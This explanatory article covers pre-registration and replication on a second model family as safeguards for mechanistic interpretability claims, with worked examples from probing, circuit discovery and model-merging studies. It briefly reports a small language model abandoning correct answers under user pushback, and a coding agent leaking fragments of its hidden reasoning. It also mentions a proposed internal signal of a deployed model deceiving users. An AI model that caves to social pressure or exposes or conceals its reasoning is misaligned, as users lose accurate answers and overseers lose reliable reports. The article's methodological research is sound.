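# Pre-registration and replication on a second model family as safeguards for claims about neural-network mechanisms

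## Mechanistic claims about neural networks and how they go wrong

Pre-registration and replication on a second model family are two safeguards for research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Researchers pre-register a study by recording their hypotheses, analysis plan and rules for deciding the outcome before the data exist or before anyone has seen them. They replicate it on a second family by repeating the experiment, usually in a reduced version, on a model from another developer's family, such as a Llama model after a first study on Qwen. Much of the work that applies these safeguards to neural networks consists of 2026 preprints by one or a few authors, so the examples are instructive but their findings are not settled.

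Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. A *mechanistic claim* states which internal parts or representations of a network produce a behaviour, and how. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers therefore have to search for the mechanism after training, among a great many candidates, and usually in one network.

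A pilot experiment reported in a 2026 preprint by Aamir and Bin Adil, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, shows how such a search can mislead. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 50 trivia questions, pushed back on its answers in four scripted styles, and recorded its next answer. The model occasionally dropped a correct answer without committing to another. This happened in 5 of 24 episodes under the "social" style, in which the user says that everyone else thinks the answer is wrong and asks for a double-check, and in 0 of 72 episodes under the other three styles combined. If the five cases were distributed at random among the 96 episodes, all five would fall in the social group about 7 times in 10,000. The pattern also had a possible explanation, since a request to double-check might prompt the reply "I can't verify that".

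The two authors then ran about four times as many questions on the same model, which raised the number of usable episodes from 96 to 636. They found nine dropped answers, two of them under the social style. Dropped answers were more common on Llama-3.2-1B, a model from another family (54 of 656), and the largest share came under the plain "Are you sure?". That share is 21 of the 54 in the paper's text but 24 in its table, and only 24 makes the table's column add up.

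That pattern concerned behaviour, but the same study also included a search for an internal "capitulation direction", which ran into similar trouble. Explaining that trouble requires some vocabulary.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token (1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B). This list passes through a stack of *layers*, 28 of them in that model. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

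$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several *attention heads*, which carry information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the information at each position separately. An *activation* is any number the network computes while processing a particular input. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Because every component adds its output to a shared stream, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and see what changes.

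The standard example of a mechanistic claim is about how a model continues repeated text. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the input "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", which a model should continue with "urs". The claim is that two attention heads produce this continuation together. At "urs", a *previous-token head* in an early layer writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", an *induction head* in a later layer finds the position that carries this information and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour.

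### Evidence for a mechanism

A researcher can test the claim with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property. If the previous-token head works as claimed, a probe on the stream after that head should recover the preceding token. To build the simplest probe, the researcher averages the activations in each of two groups and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a *direction* in the space of activations, and a new case scores high if its activations lie far along it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

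Whether a network uses a component or direction is a causal question, so researchers test it with *interventions*. They remove a component's output (ablation), replace it with the output from a different input (patching), or add a direction to the residual stream (steering), and then measure the change in behaviour. The induction head is necessary for copying if copying fails without it, and the circuit is sufficient if copying survives when everything outside it receives activations from a corrupted input. Barez and colleagues report that ablations support the induction story in small attention-only models and that the mechanism is more complicated in larger ones. A null result is harder to interpret because networks often have redundant pathways, and one may take over when another is removed.

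Both methods require the researcher to know what to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. People or other models then try to name each dictionary entry, or *feature*, from the inputs that activate it. Features can look very convincing, but they also depend on chance in training. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features remain the same.

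### Analytic freedom

Every method above requires the researcher to choose a layer, token position, metric, set of prompts, and threshold for counting a result as an effect. Suppose a researcher tests 20 attention heads, none of which is involved in the behaviour, using a threshold that gives each test a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing them all at the same threshold would produce about seven false positives on average if none were involved. Real tests are correlated because neighbouring layers carry much the same residual stream, which lowers the 64% somewhat, but testing each head with several metrics and prompt sets raises it again.

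A researcher who runs only one analysis has the same problem if they would have chosen another had the data looked different, and they are less likely to notice it.

The pilot with the trivia questions looks like partly a case of this. All five dropped answers could have fallen in any one of the four styles, and allowing for that raises the probability from 7 in 10,000 to roughly 3 in 1,000, which is still low. The rest of the explanation must be either bad luck or other patterns that would have been just as striking and that nobody had listed. Those patterns can't be counted without a list made before the data came in.

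Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a capitulation direction inside the network by fitting a difference-of-averages probe to separate episodes in which the model went on to give a wrong answer from those in which it held firm. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation ranks above a randomly chosen episode in which the model held firm; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 52 pilot episodes the probe reached 0.81, and it scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer. This consistency was a warning sign, because with 1,536 dimensions and 52 points, the method will separate almost any labelling of the points used to fit it. When they scored each question with a probe fitted only on the other questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. In the full experiment the best layer reached 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, well under the pass mark of 0.70 they had set beforehand, while the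 same procedure picked out a control direction (whether the prompt contained any pushback at all) perfectly in both models.

Mahale (2026), in the single-author preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far defensible choices can change a published claim, using circuit discovery on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, took every option from a published implementation, and ran 15,840 combinations. Fixed code then turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour arises and how spread out it is. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement, with 41% of the total, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common, with 28%,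 placed it in late layers.

Part of that disagreement is about circuit size, but when size is held fixed and dropped from the statement, 27% of pairs still disagree about whether the layers are early, middle or late. The surviving combinations also lean heavily towards one of the four metrics, so 73% is not a general rate. Even so, an analyst who wanted either an early-layer or a late-layer explanation could have found a respectable pipeline to support it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard make a related complaint in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation and warn that relying on a single unstable estimate can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Selective reporting makes the problem worse, and Barez and colleagues complain that existing work often presents carefully selected examples and may leave out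 failures.

Pre-registration limits analytic freedom by making researchers choose their analysis before they see the results. If the plan names the layer, the metric and the passing threshold, the other 19 tests can no longer supply the headline finding. They can still be reported as *exploratory* results that suggest predictions for later work, alongside the *confirmatory* result from the planned test. Pre-registration helps most when the result is bad. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint that applies pre-registered thresholds to small transformers, notes that a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". Pre-registration does not ensure that the chosen analysis is the right one. A researcher who had registered one of Mahale's combinations would have reported it honestly but might still have reached the opposite answer from a colleague who had registered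 another.

### Findings that belong to one model

Even a real effect, correctly analyzed, may be specific to one network. Aamir and Bin Adil compared two of their pushback styles, "Are you sure?" and an emotional appeal, question by question. In Qwen, there were 32 questions on which only the plain doubt made the model switch to a wrong answer, and 13 on which only the emotional appeal did. In Llama, only the emotional appeal caused a switch on 32 questions, and only the plain doubt did on 8. These differences are in opposite directions, and both remain significant after correction for the six comparisons made per model. Aamir and Bin Adil specified the test before running any comparison, though they disclose that for Llama they singled out this pair after looking at provisional labels. A study of Qwen alone could have correctly reported that plain doubt was more effective than emotional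 appeal, but readers would have been wrong to expect the same of Llama.

The position of a component inside a network can be an accident of training. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, gives the example "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects". If the participation of individual neurons is unstable, this statement describes an implementation detail rather than a stable phenomenon. The induction claim is worded more cautiously, in terms of what two heads do rather than where they sit, so it can at least be tested on another model. Rai and colleagues note that many studies of features and circuits used toy or small models. If the findings do not carry over, every new model needs its own investigation.

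Replicating a finding on a second model family is a stricter test of whether it generalizes than replicating it on another size of the same model. Models in the same family share an architecture and a training recipe, and either could be the reason for the finding. A model from another developer differs in both, and in much of its training data.

### Reproduction, replication and tests of generality

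Different sciences use "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways, so the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) set its own definitions. As quoted in Library Carpentry's training page *Overview of Scientific Reproducibility*, reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability means consistent results across studies that ask the same question and each obtain their own data. In machine learning, *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) reserves replicability for cases where a different person or team writes its own code. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) separates direct replication, which keeps the design and varies the implementation, from conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis with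 a new design.

For mechanistic claims three working definitions will do:

- *Reproduction* uses the same data and the same code. Anyone who reruns the analysis of the trivia pilot should get 5 in 24 again. Since the authors had the model always pick its most probable next token, even fresh answers to the same questions should come out the same, so a rerun checks the arithmetic and tells nobody anything new about the model.
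- *Replication* uses new data to test the same claim about the same model. The larger Qwen run was one, and the pattern did not survive it.
- A *test of generality* takes the claim to a system that the original data did not cover, such as Llama.

By these definitions, an experiment on a second model family tests generality, but researchers, including Mahale, tend to call it a replication. Philosophers dispute what a replication is. The loose usage is harmless as long as readers remember that a negative result on the second family could mean either that the original finding was noise or that it was true of the first family but not the second.

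### Why one safeguard does not replace the other

Pre-registering a study of one model does not show whether its findings hold for other models. Mahale fixed the plan, the thresholds and two alternative abstracts before the main run, but the paper makes no claim beyond GPT-2 small and one task. Mahale had registered a second experiment, on Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

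The reverse gap is less obvious because agreement between two families looks like strong evidence however it came about. A researcher who may report any of the same 20 worthless tests on each model finds "something" in both with probability $0.64 \times 0.64 \approx 0.41$. If she must instead choose one test that succeeded on the first model and repeat it unchanged on the second, the probability drops to $0.64 \times 0.05 \approx 0.03$. Nearly all of the second model's value as evidence against chance therefore comes from committing to the test before seeing that model's data.

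Other parts of machine learning also treat the two questions separately. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of privacy-preserving training methods, grades 11 papers on both reliability and generalizability. Reliability includes, for example, whether a result rests on one run or on the average of five, and generalizability includes whether it covers more than one task and dataset.

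The trivia pilot shows the risk of moving to a second model family before collecting more data on the first. Had Aamir and Bin Adil gone straight from the 50 questions on Qwen to Llama, they would have seen dropped answers cluster under the social style in Qwen and under "Are you sure?" in Llama. The natural conclusion would have been that each family has its own trigger for abandoning an answer. That conclusion would have matched their genuine finding about plain doubt and emotional appeals, but the Qwen half of it would have been noise, which only more data from the same Qwen model could reveal.

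## Forms of pre-registration and how outsiders can check them

Writing a plan in advance disciplines a researcher even if nobody else sees it. Readers can rely on the plan only if they know that the text has not changed, that it existed on the date claimed, and that the researcher had not yet seen the results. Some forms of registration establish the text and the date very well, but none establishes whether the researcher had already seen the results. In research on neural networks, most of the difficulty in relying on a plan comes from this last condition.

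Medical researchers set up trial registries in the 1960s, at first to help recruit patients. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, trace modern pre-registration to parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a policy that experimenters should state their hypotheses and outline their experiments before starting.

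### Private files, hashes and repository commits

The weakest form of pre-registration is a dated file on the researcher's own computer. It proves nothing to an outsider, because the researcher can edit the file and reset its date.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If a researcher publishes the hash of a plan in January and the plan itself in June, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same. The plan stays secret in between, which helps researchers who worry about competitors. But a hash doesn't show when it was made, so the evidence for its date is only as reliable as the place where the researcher published it. A dishonest researcher can also publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the one that came true. Three yes-or-no predictions, for example,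 have eight possible outcomes, so eight plans would cover them all. Readers can catch this only if they can see how many hashes the researcher published.

Git, the system most programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, gives each saved version, or *commit*, a hash that depends on its content and on every commit before it, so nobody can alter an old plan without changing all the later hashes. The date is much less secure, because it comes from the researcher's own computer, which she can set to any time, and she can rewrite the whole history before uploading it. Outsiders can date a commit only from a copy that someone else holds, such as the hosting site's record of the upload or an archive's snapshot. If she commits a plan in May but uploads it in July together with the results, readers can verify its May date no better than they could for a private file. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas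 and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, suggest commits as a very lightweight but effective procedure. That seems right for honest authors, provided they upload the plan straight away.

In 2026 one researcher used commits in this way for a project on toy transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters, with code written largely by an AI assistant. The hypothesis was that the residual stream contains a piece of information if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. A model that continues paths through a maze needs the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. So the researcher committed a prediction that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one, then trained the model and found a gap of 0.15.

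The researcher loosened the hypothesis to allow for attention copying early tokens forward, and four days after the first commit added two predictions about a model of web-server logs. The first was that the size of the first request in a session would be present, because attention can copy it. It was present, with a gap of 0.17. The second was that a running count of large responses would be absent, because the model would have to compute it. The gap was 0.29, or 0.22 after a correction for position in the session that the researcher thought of afterwards, so this prediction failed too.

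An outsider cannot rule out that the researcher trained a maze model before the commit, since a model with two million parameters trains quickly. But nobody who had already seen 0.15 would have registered a ceiling of 0.10. A failed prediction is therefore good evidence that the registration was sincere, while a successful one could have been registered after seeing the result. This makes the project's two failures more trustworthy than its one success, at least as a record of what the researcher expected.

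### Forum posts and registries

When a researcher posts a plan on a public research forum, the site dates it, readers and web archives may keep copies, and critics can object to the design while there is still time to change it. In 2026, another researcher posted a plan to test whether *quantization* (storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory) changes representations linked to distress in a small Qwen model. The researcher disclosed in the post that the first check on the distress measure had been impossible to pass, because the model hardly ever expressed frustration at full precision. The researcher then wrote a harsher set of conversations and set five targets for it. The conversations missed two targets in the first pilot and, after revision, met all five in the second.

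Pre-registration should prevent researchers from tuning a test until it works. The researcher's defence is that they tuned this test using only the full-precision model, before any output from a quantized model existed. Readers have to trust this claim, but they know exactly what it is. The format's main weakness is that authors can usually edit or delete their posts, so a careful reader wants an archived copy.

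The Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted are registries, websites that store a study plan with a time stamp. The author may keep the plan private until the study is finished. Because the website sets the date, an entry proves that the plan existed by then. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reproduces the AsPredicted form, a short list of questions that begins with whether any data already exist. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a fraudulent researcher can register several versions of a study, or register a study after running it. Privacy makes the first fraud easier, because readers never see the versions that the researcher leaves out.

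Vague plans are probably a bigger problem than fraud, and a time stamp on a vague plan protects very little. Bakker and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 53 plans from each of two OSF formats, one with detailed instructions and one with hardly any. The detailed format left less room for opportunistic choices, but neither format removed it. The scorers agreed on the number of hypotheses in a plan only 14% of the time.

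Outsiders have to read a pre-registration to check that it covers a paper's claims. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) studied 16 effects from psychology and credited their high replication rate to practices such as large samples and pre-registration. They stated that they had pre-registered all their confirmatory analyses, including those of the overall project, and gave an OSF address. Bak-Coleman and Devezer replied that no plan mentioned the comparison behind the title or defined replicability. The definition mattered because Protzko and colleagues counted any significant replication in the predicted direction as a success, whether or not it agreed with the original estimate, and included laboratories' replications of their own findings.

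Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University and a co-author of Hofman's, went through the OSF files in November 2023. She found a 2018 plan for an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and a 2019 plan for exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. The notebooks containing the main results were added about a year later. The critics had emailed the authors a week before Hullman's search, but the authors could not yet say whether a matching plan existed. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, partly because of the missing pre-registration. Several of the authors were leading advocates of pre-registration. The registry had worked properly and every file was dated, but the reviewers had apparently seen the address and assumed it led to the right plan.

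### Review before the results exist

In a *registered report*, the author submits the plan to a journal before running the study. Reviewers criticise it, the author revises it, and the journal then promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the author follows the plan and declares any changes. Several people outside the project have therefore read the plan and judged it adequate by a known date. This is the only form that does much to reduce unpublished failures, because a disappointing result doesn't stop the paper from being published.

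The best-known evidence that this matters comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports they could find up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A short calculation shows why 96% is suspicious. If a fraction $\pi$ of the hypotheses are true, a study detects a true effect with probability $1-\beta$ (its power), and a false hypothesis passes with probability $\alpha$, the expected share of positive results is

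$$P(+) = \pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha .$$

With 80% power, a common target, and $\alpha = 0.05$, the expected share of positive results is only 80% even if every hypothesis is true. A literature with 96% positive results must therefore have left out some negative results or turned them into positive ones. Under the same assumptions, a share of 44% would mean that about half the hypotheses were true, which seems plausible for ordinary research.

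However, the comparison is observational. Authors chose the format and may have chosen registered reports for ideas they doubted. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, which researchers often undertake because they are sceptical of the earlier work. Among the other 30, the share of positive results was still only half, so replications do not explain much of the gap. The study also cannot separate the effect of a fixed plan from the effect of guaranteed publication, so it gives little reason to expect the same benefit from a plan that an author uploads without that guarantee.

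Machine-learning researchers first tried the format on a small scale at a 2019 workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). In the call for papers, ICCV's *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (2019), the organisers complained that reviewers were tempted to reward small gains on benchmarks over other scientific merits. VisionBib's computer-vision bibliography, *Journals starting with prer* (2021), lists seven papers from the workshop.

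NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a fuller pilot in December 2020. The organisers described the procedure in *The pre-registration experiment*. Authors submitted a normal paper with an experimental protocol in place of results, reviewers assessed the argument and the design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers besides the preface. The contents list doesn't show how many accepted proposals led to no published results. That number would be more interesting, since the format is designed to get failed experiments published and should be judged by how often it does so.

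The organisers repeated the exercise a year later, saying in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* that the community had asked for it. According to the timetable in NeurIPS's *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021), authors submitted proposals on 19 September 2021, answered their reviewers in early October and had a decision by 22 October. Papers with results were due the following spring. A second volume of proceedings appeared in 2022, with a preface by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues. Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had seemingly not led to publications or changed practice. They were wrong about the publications, but their doubt about practice is harder to dismiss.

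These workshops borrowed the review procedure from psychology, but an author who submits a paper without results may already have some. Getting results beforehand is easier in computer vision, where it may take only a weekend of computing, than in psychology, where the author would have to recruit and test participants in secret. Review makes cheating less convenient because reviewers may ask for a different design, but if experiments are easy to run, the author can secretly run that one too.

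### A template for predictive modelling

Hofman and colleagues took a lighter approach, without reviewers, for predictive modelling. Researchers in this field fit models to training data, choose among them with validation data, and evaluate the chosen model once on untouched test data. This routine already guards against some self-deception, but researchers can still change the problem until it looks easy.

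Hofman and colleagues give an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will receive at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both during training could publish the first as a success and leave out the second without misusing the test data.

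Their template therefore has two stages. Before training, the researcher writes down the question, the outcome, the input variables, the data split, the measure of success and the baselines. At this point she may check the data for missing values or the range of a variable, but may not look at how variables relate to the outcome. After training, and before opening the test data, she records the final model, its random seeds and settings, any previous access to the test data, and every departure from the first stage. The second stage lets her change the plan as long as she reports the changes before the final test.

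Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the template in individual 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict signs of depression in teenagers from survey answers. Beforehand, the researchers gave them training data with the outcome columns shuffled, so the students could study each variable but not find out which ones predicted depression.

Several students had trouble writing a plan. They listed options they might try instead of committing to one, and had to be reminded to choose how they would handle missing values or define the outcome. One had registered filling in missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Five of the six students saw benefits in the procedure. But when the interviewers asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three of the six, including two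 who saw benefits, described steps that involved going back to the test data. That would spoil the estimate unless they reported it.

Six students at one university are too few to measure an effect, and their reputations did not depend on the result. Still, the sessions suggest that people can fill in the form correctly and miss its purpose. A blog post presenting the template, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023), cautions that registration cannot guarantee that a study measures what it is supposed to, though it may make authors notice when their goal has drifted.

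### Looking first and registering afterwards

Clinical trials have a clear point by which to register, before the first patient is assigned to a treatment. Søgaard and colleagues could find no such point in language-processing research, where most studies reuse existing data. They imagine the physician Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries to test two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. He examines the soldiers, sees that only the hypothesis about the brain looks promising, registers that one, and returns to the same soldiers to confirm it. His registration is dated and public, and he follows it exactly, but it is worthless as a prediction because he had already examined the soldiers when he made it.

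Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a researcher ran an experiment on a public model before registering it. The weights of Qwen, Llama and Pythia models are free to download, many of the test prompts are standard, and a probe or an ablation on a small model can take minutes. The run may leave no record except a file on the researcher's own machine, whereas a psychologist who tests participants before registering leaves records of payments and appointments.

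Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, provides an unusually precise example, although the study concerns an agent's behaviour rather than its internal mechanism. Renor tested whether a small coding agent does better when software reminds it of its last finding. He froze the plan by fixing a version of it with a hash and logging every later change. The log shows that he settled the final form of the primary analysis five minutes before the first commit of results, and he reports this as a deviation from the original plan.

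The log shows the order of two commits, but not what Renor had seen before he fixed the analysis. Since each task could run for up to an hour, at least some of the results had almost certainly come in by then. This matters little here because the agent solved 29 of 48 tasks with the reminder and 25 without, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.22$). A registered check that averaged over all available runs gave a somewhat smaller difference. If the analysis had produced $p = 0.01$, readers would have had to trust that he had not chosen it for that reason.

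Renor then registered 50 further tasks before running any of them. The agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without, bringing the totals to 47 and 48 out of 98. He had also noticed on the first computing service that the agent leaked fragments of its hidden reasoning in 6 of 16 runs with the reminder and in none without it. He fixed that pattern as a test before reading the corresponding results from a second service, where the agent leaked fragments in 5 of 32 runs both with and without the reminder. Registering the extra tasks gives stronger protection because their results did not exist at the time. For the leaks, he claims only that he had not yet read the results, which nobody else can check.

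The most reliable approach is to register before the data can exist. Mechanism researchers can do this by registering a plan for a model that its developer has not yet released. Anyone can look up the release date, and nobody outside the company could have run the experiment earlier. New prompts written after registration help less, because the author may already know how the model behaves on similar ones. A researcher who trains a model from scratch, as in the maze project, controls when the data are created, but outsiders still cannot tell whether there was an earlier attempt.

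A colleague could also hold back part of the prompts, or hand over activations with shuffled labels, as Hofman and colleagues did with their survey data, and release the real labels once the plan is public. Outsiders then have two people's word instead of one. Without such a colleague, an honest list of everything the author has already run on the model is more useful than a time stamp, because readers can see from it which results the plan cannot have predicted.

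Søgaard and colleagues also raise a problem with any strict rule. If researchers must register before anyone collects the data, each dataset can support only one registered study, and few papers in their field introduce new data. In their paper, written partly as a dialogue, the defender of pre-registration replies that pressure to create new test data would be a good thing. The defender's argument seems the better one for mechanism research, because prompts are easy to write and new models appear every few weeks.

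### Cost, exploration and false assurance

Pre-registration was rare in language-processing research when van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for it in 2021. They searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned it, two of which reported pre-registered studies. The objections critics have raised since then also apply to mechanism research, some more strongly than others.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience writing a plan adds little work, and much of the plan ends up in the paper anyway. Committing it as a text file takes a minute. Peer review of the plan takes longer. The 2021 NeurIPS workshop took 33 days from submission to decision, which is a long wait before an experiment that may run in an afternoon. Review also takes up the time of reviewers, who are mostly researchers with their own papers to write. Early review could still save money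 when the experiment is expensive, for example if it requires training a large model.

The loss of exploration is a more serious worry in a young field. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who say of their own applied work that their "most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". Søgaard and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structure. The researchers could hardly have listed in advance every pattern that might prove interesting. The usual reply is that exploratory work doesn't need registration as long as it is labelled as exploratory. One of Hofman's students worried that the template would have ruled out an earlier project on transformers, then realised that the project had been exploratory.

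That reply holds in principle, but the critic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue points out that if registration becomes a badge of honour, supervisors will steer students towards safe questions that they can register. The defender answers that she would welcome this, which is not very reassuring. A partial remedy is to register the limits of a search instead of a single choice. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposes this for hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. A mechanism researcher could likewise register that she will search all 28 layers of a model and correct for multiple comparisons.

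Some researchers fear that a public plan gives their idea away. Private registration avoids this, but Søgaard and colleagues describe how someone can still register an attractive idea, discourage others from pursuing it, and never run the experiment. Without the registration, two groups might have done the work and checked each other's results. Mechanistic claims are rarely replicated independently, so a second group would do better to ignore the first group's claim to priority and run the study anyway.

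The best-supported objection to pre-registration is that it can give false assurance. The Protzko affair shows that experts can approve a registration that does not cover the main claim. Hofman and colleagues also warn that careful researchers may be the most likely to register, which would make registered studies look more reliable even if registration did nothing. Defenders mostly accept these points but reply that a reader with a dated plan can at least compare it with the paper. They are right, but this check depends on readers making the comparison and on authors making it easy by listing each planned analysis next to its result.

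As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require reviewed registration only for confirmatory work in which a false positive could do real harm, such as tools for medical or legal decisions. They would exempt the rest of the field because its mistakes do little harm and are quickly corrected. Most studies of small models would be exempt. Registration would still be required for a claim that some internal direction reveals when a deployed model is deceiving its users, because people who relied on that claim might switch off other safeguards.

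## What a pre-registered plan for a mechanism experiment contains

A pre-registered plan restricts only the choices it covers. If it fixes the layer but not the metric, the researcher can still try several metrics and report the best one without violating the plan. A plan for a mechanism experiment should therefore cover the hypothesis, the quantity measured, the layers and token positions, the strength of each intervention, the controls, the numerical checks, the unit of analysis, the exclusions and the decision rule. It should also record how confident the researcher is and what she will conclude if the effect is in the opposite direction.

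Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, fixed nearly all of these items for a study of merged language models and kept every version of the plan, from v1.0 to v1.6. The plan is a useful example partly because several of its items went wrong. The study is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and Zhu used language models to help with the code and drafting, so its conclusions about merging still need independent checks.

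### The hypothesis and the quantity measured

A developer can train one copy of a model on computer code and another on safety, and record how each run changed the weights. Adding both sets of changes to the original weights often produces a merged model with both skills. When the merged model performs badly, researchers usually blame interference between the two sets of changes. Zhu wanted to know whether measurements of interference inside the network track anything useful.

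Zhu ran each prompt through four versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B: the original, the code version, the safety version and the merged one. Suppose that at some layer one number in the residual stream is 10 in the original, 12 in the code version and 13 in the safety version. If the two changes simply added up, the merged model would have 15. If it has 16, the extra 1 is interference. The *cross-term* is this leftover, computed for every number in the stream after a given layer:

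$$I = h^{\text{merged}} - h^{\text{code}} - h^{\text{safety}} + h^{\text{original}} .$$

The cross-term at a layer includes everything passed on from earlier layers. To isolate what one layer adds, Zhu gave all four versions of the layer the same input and took the same four-way difference of their outputs. This difference is called *local generation*.

A hypothesis has to be a falsifiable claim about such a number. "Interference explains bad merges" would be too vague to register. Zhu, for example, predicted that local generation would be between 1.3 and 2.0 times as large in the code-and-safety merge as in a merge of code and math.

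Zhu also needed a measure of interference in the model's output, and used a ratio of two average distances between next-token probabilities:

$$R = \frac{\text{distance from the merged model to the additive prediction}}{\text{distance from the merged model to the original}} .$$

The additive prediction is what the output would be if the two changes added up. An intervention succeeds if it lowers $R$. However, an intervention on the merged model also changes the model's distance from the original, which is the denominator of $R$, so $R$ could fall only because the denominator grew. Version 1.1 of the plan prevented this by keeping the denominator at its value before the intervention.

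### Layers, strengths and controls

Zhu's main intervention was to subtract the cross-term from the merged model's residual stream. The plan specified subtracting it at the last token of the prompt, at depths 3, 8, 14, 20 and 25 of the 28-layer network, and at five strengths from zero to twice the cross-term. Strength 1 removes the cross-term exactly, and strength 0 tests the code because it must leave the output unchanged to the last bit.

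The result depended heavily on depth. Removing the cross-term at depth 3 or 8 had almost no effect on the output, because later layers rebuilt it nearly completely. Removing it at depth 20 or 25 produced most of the effect. A researcher who chose the depth after seeing these results could have reported that interference was either easy or impossible to remove. Zhu had committed in the plan to using all five depths, and the average reduction across them was about 19%.

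Any change to the residual stream may alter the output, so the plan needed controls that made equally large changes in other directions. One control used the cross-term direction from another prompt, one used a direction from a different task, one combined the correct components with the wrong signs, and one used a random direction. The real cross-term reduced the measured interference more than all four controls did, with all three training seeds. The different-task and wrong-sign controls increased the interference, which rules out the possibility that any change of that size would reduce it.

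### Numerical checks and the rounding audit

The cross-term is a small difference between large numbers, so rounding errors can exceed it. Zhu planned three checks. Four runs of an identical model had to give a cross-term of exactly zero. The cross-term before the first layer also had to be zero, because the training had not changed that part of the network. Zhu also shifted the stored activations by half the smallest step their number format allows, and would have declared a layer uninterpretable if its signal had been smaller than the resulting change. All 1,296 cells in the first main experiment passed, and in the main setting the signal was at least ten times as large as that change.

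Most of the measured local generation was rounding error. Version v1.2 had specified a 16-bit number format for this experiment, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, local generation was nearly the same for every pair of tasks and every type of prompt, which could have been mistaken for a general law of the network. Version v1.6 then added an audit that recomputed local generation from the same inputs in 32-bit arithmetic. The recomputed value was 23% of the original for code and safety and 14% for code and math, and its direction barely matched the original. The error came mainly from rounding the weights, which affects every task alike. The planned check missed this error because it tested only the rounding of stored activations.

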